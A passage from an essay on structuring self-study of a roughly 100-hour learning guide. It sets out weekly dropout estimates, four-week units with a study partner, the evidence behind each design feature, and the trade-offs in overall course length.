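The length matters because each week is another chance to stop. If 5% of learners stop each week, 42% are left after 17 weeks and 19% after 32. (The 5% is an assumption. BlueDot's March 2024 course lost about 3% a week during the taught part, with groups and facilitators.)

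In the second version, the learner studies in four-week units with a partner who is using the same guide. They meet online for an hour every Wednesday. In each of the first three weeks, they spend the other five hours on exercises they chose in advance, so each unit covers 15 hours of the guide. In the fourth week, they use those five hours to catch up and produce something they can show, such as a working notebook or a two-page explanation.

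| Feature | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| A set amount of specific work | Large randomised trials in which university students set task goals |
| The same partner each week | Short randomised trials with mixed results, mostly involving a shared reward |
| A weekly meeting | Attendance records from selected cohort courses; randomised trials of coaching, which is more intensive |
| Time to catch up | One small randomised experiment in which many successful students fell behind and recovered |
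| An output every four weeks | A theoretical model that favours splitting effort evenly; BlueDot's before-and-after comparison, with several changes at once |
| An AI tutor between meetings | Anecdotes, plus a matched comparison of students helped by human volunteers |

Short units mean more new starts, and learners in two Harvard courses were more likely to leave when a new chapter began. The partners should therefore choose the next unit's first exercise and set the date of its first meeting before they finish the current unit. They could also agree on a small forfeit, such as Mukobi's $20, but the trials with smokers suggest that most people would decline, and a partner who dislikes the idea may be harder to keep.

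With these arrangements, the whole guide takes 28 weeks instead of 17, because it needs seven units at 15 hours per unit. The learner can avoid this by choosing the most useful 45 hours and planning only three units. After 12 weeks they will have done less than half of the guide but will have three pieces of work to show a mentor or include in an application. They can then decide whether the other 55 hours are worth doing.
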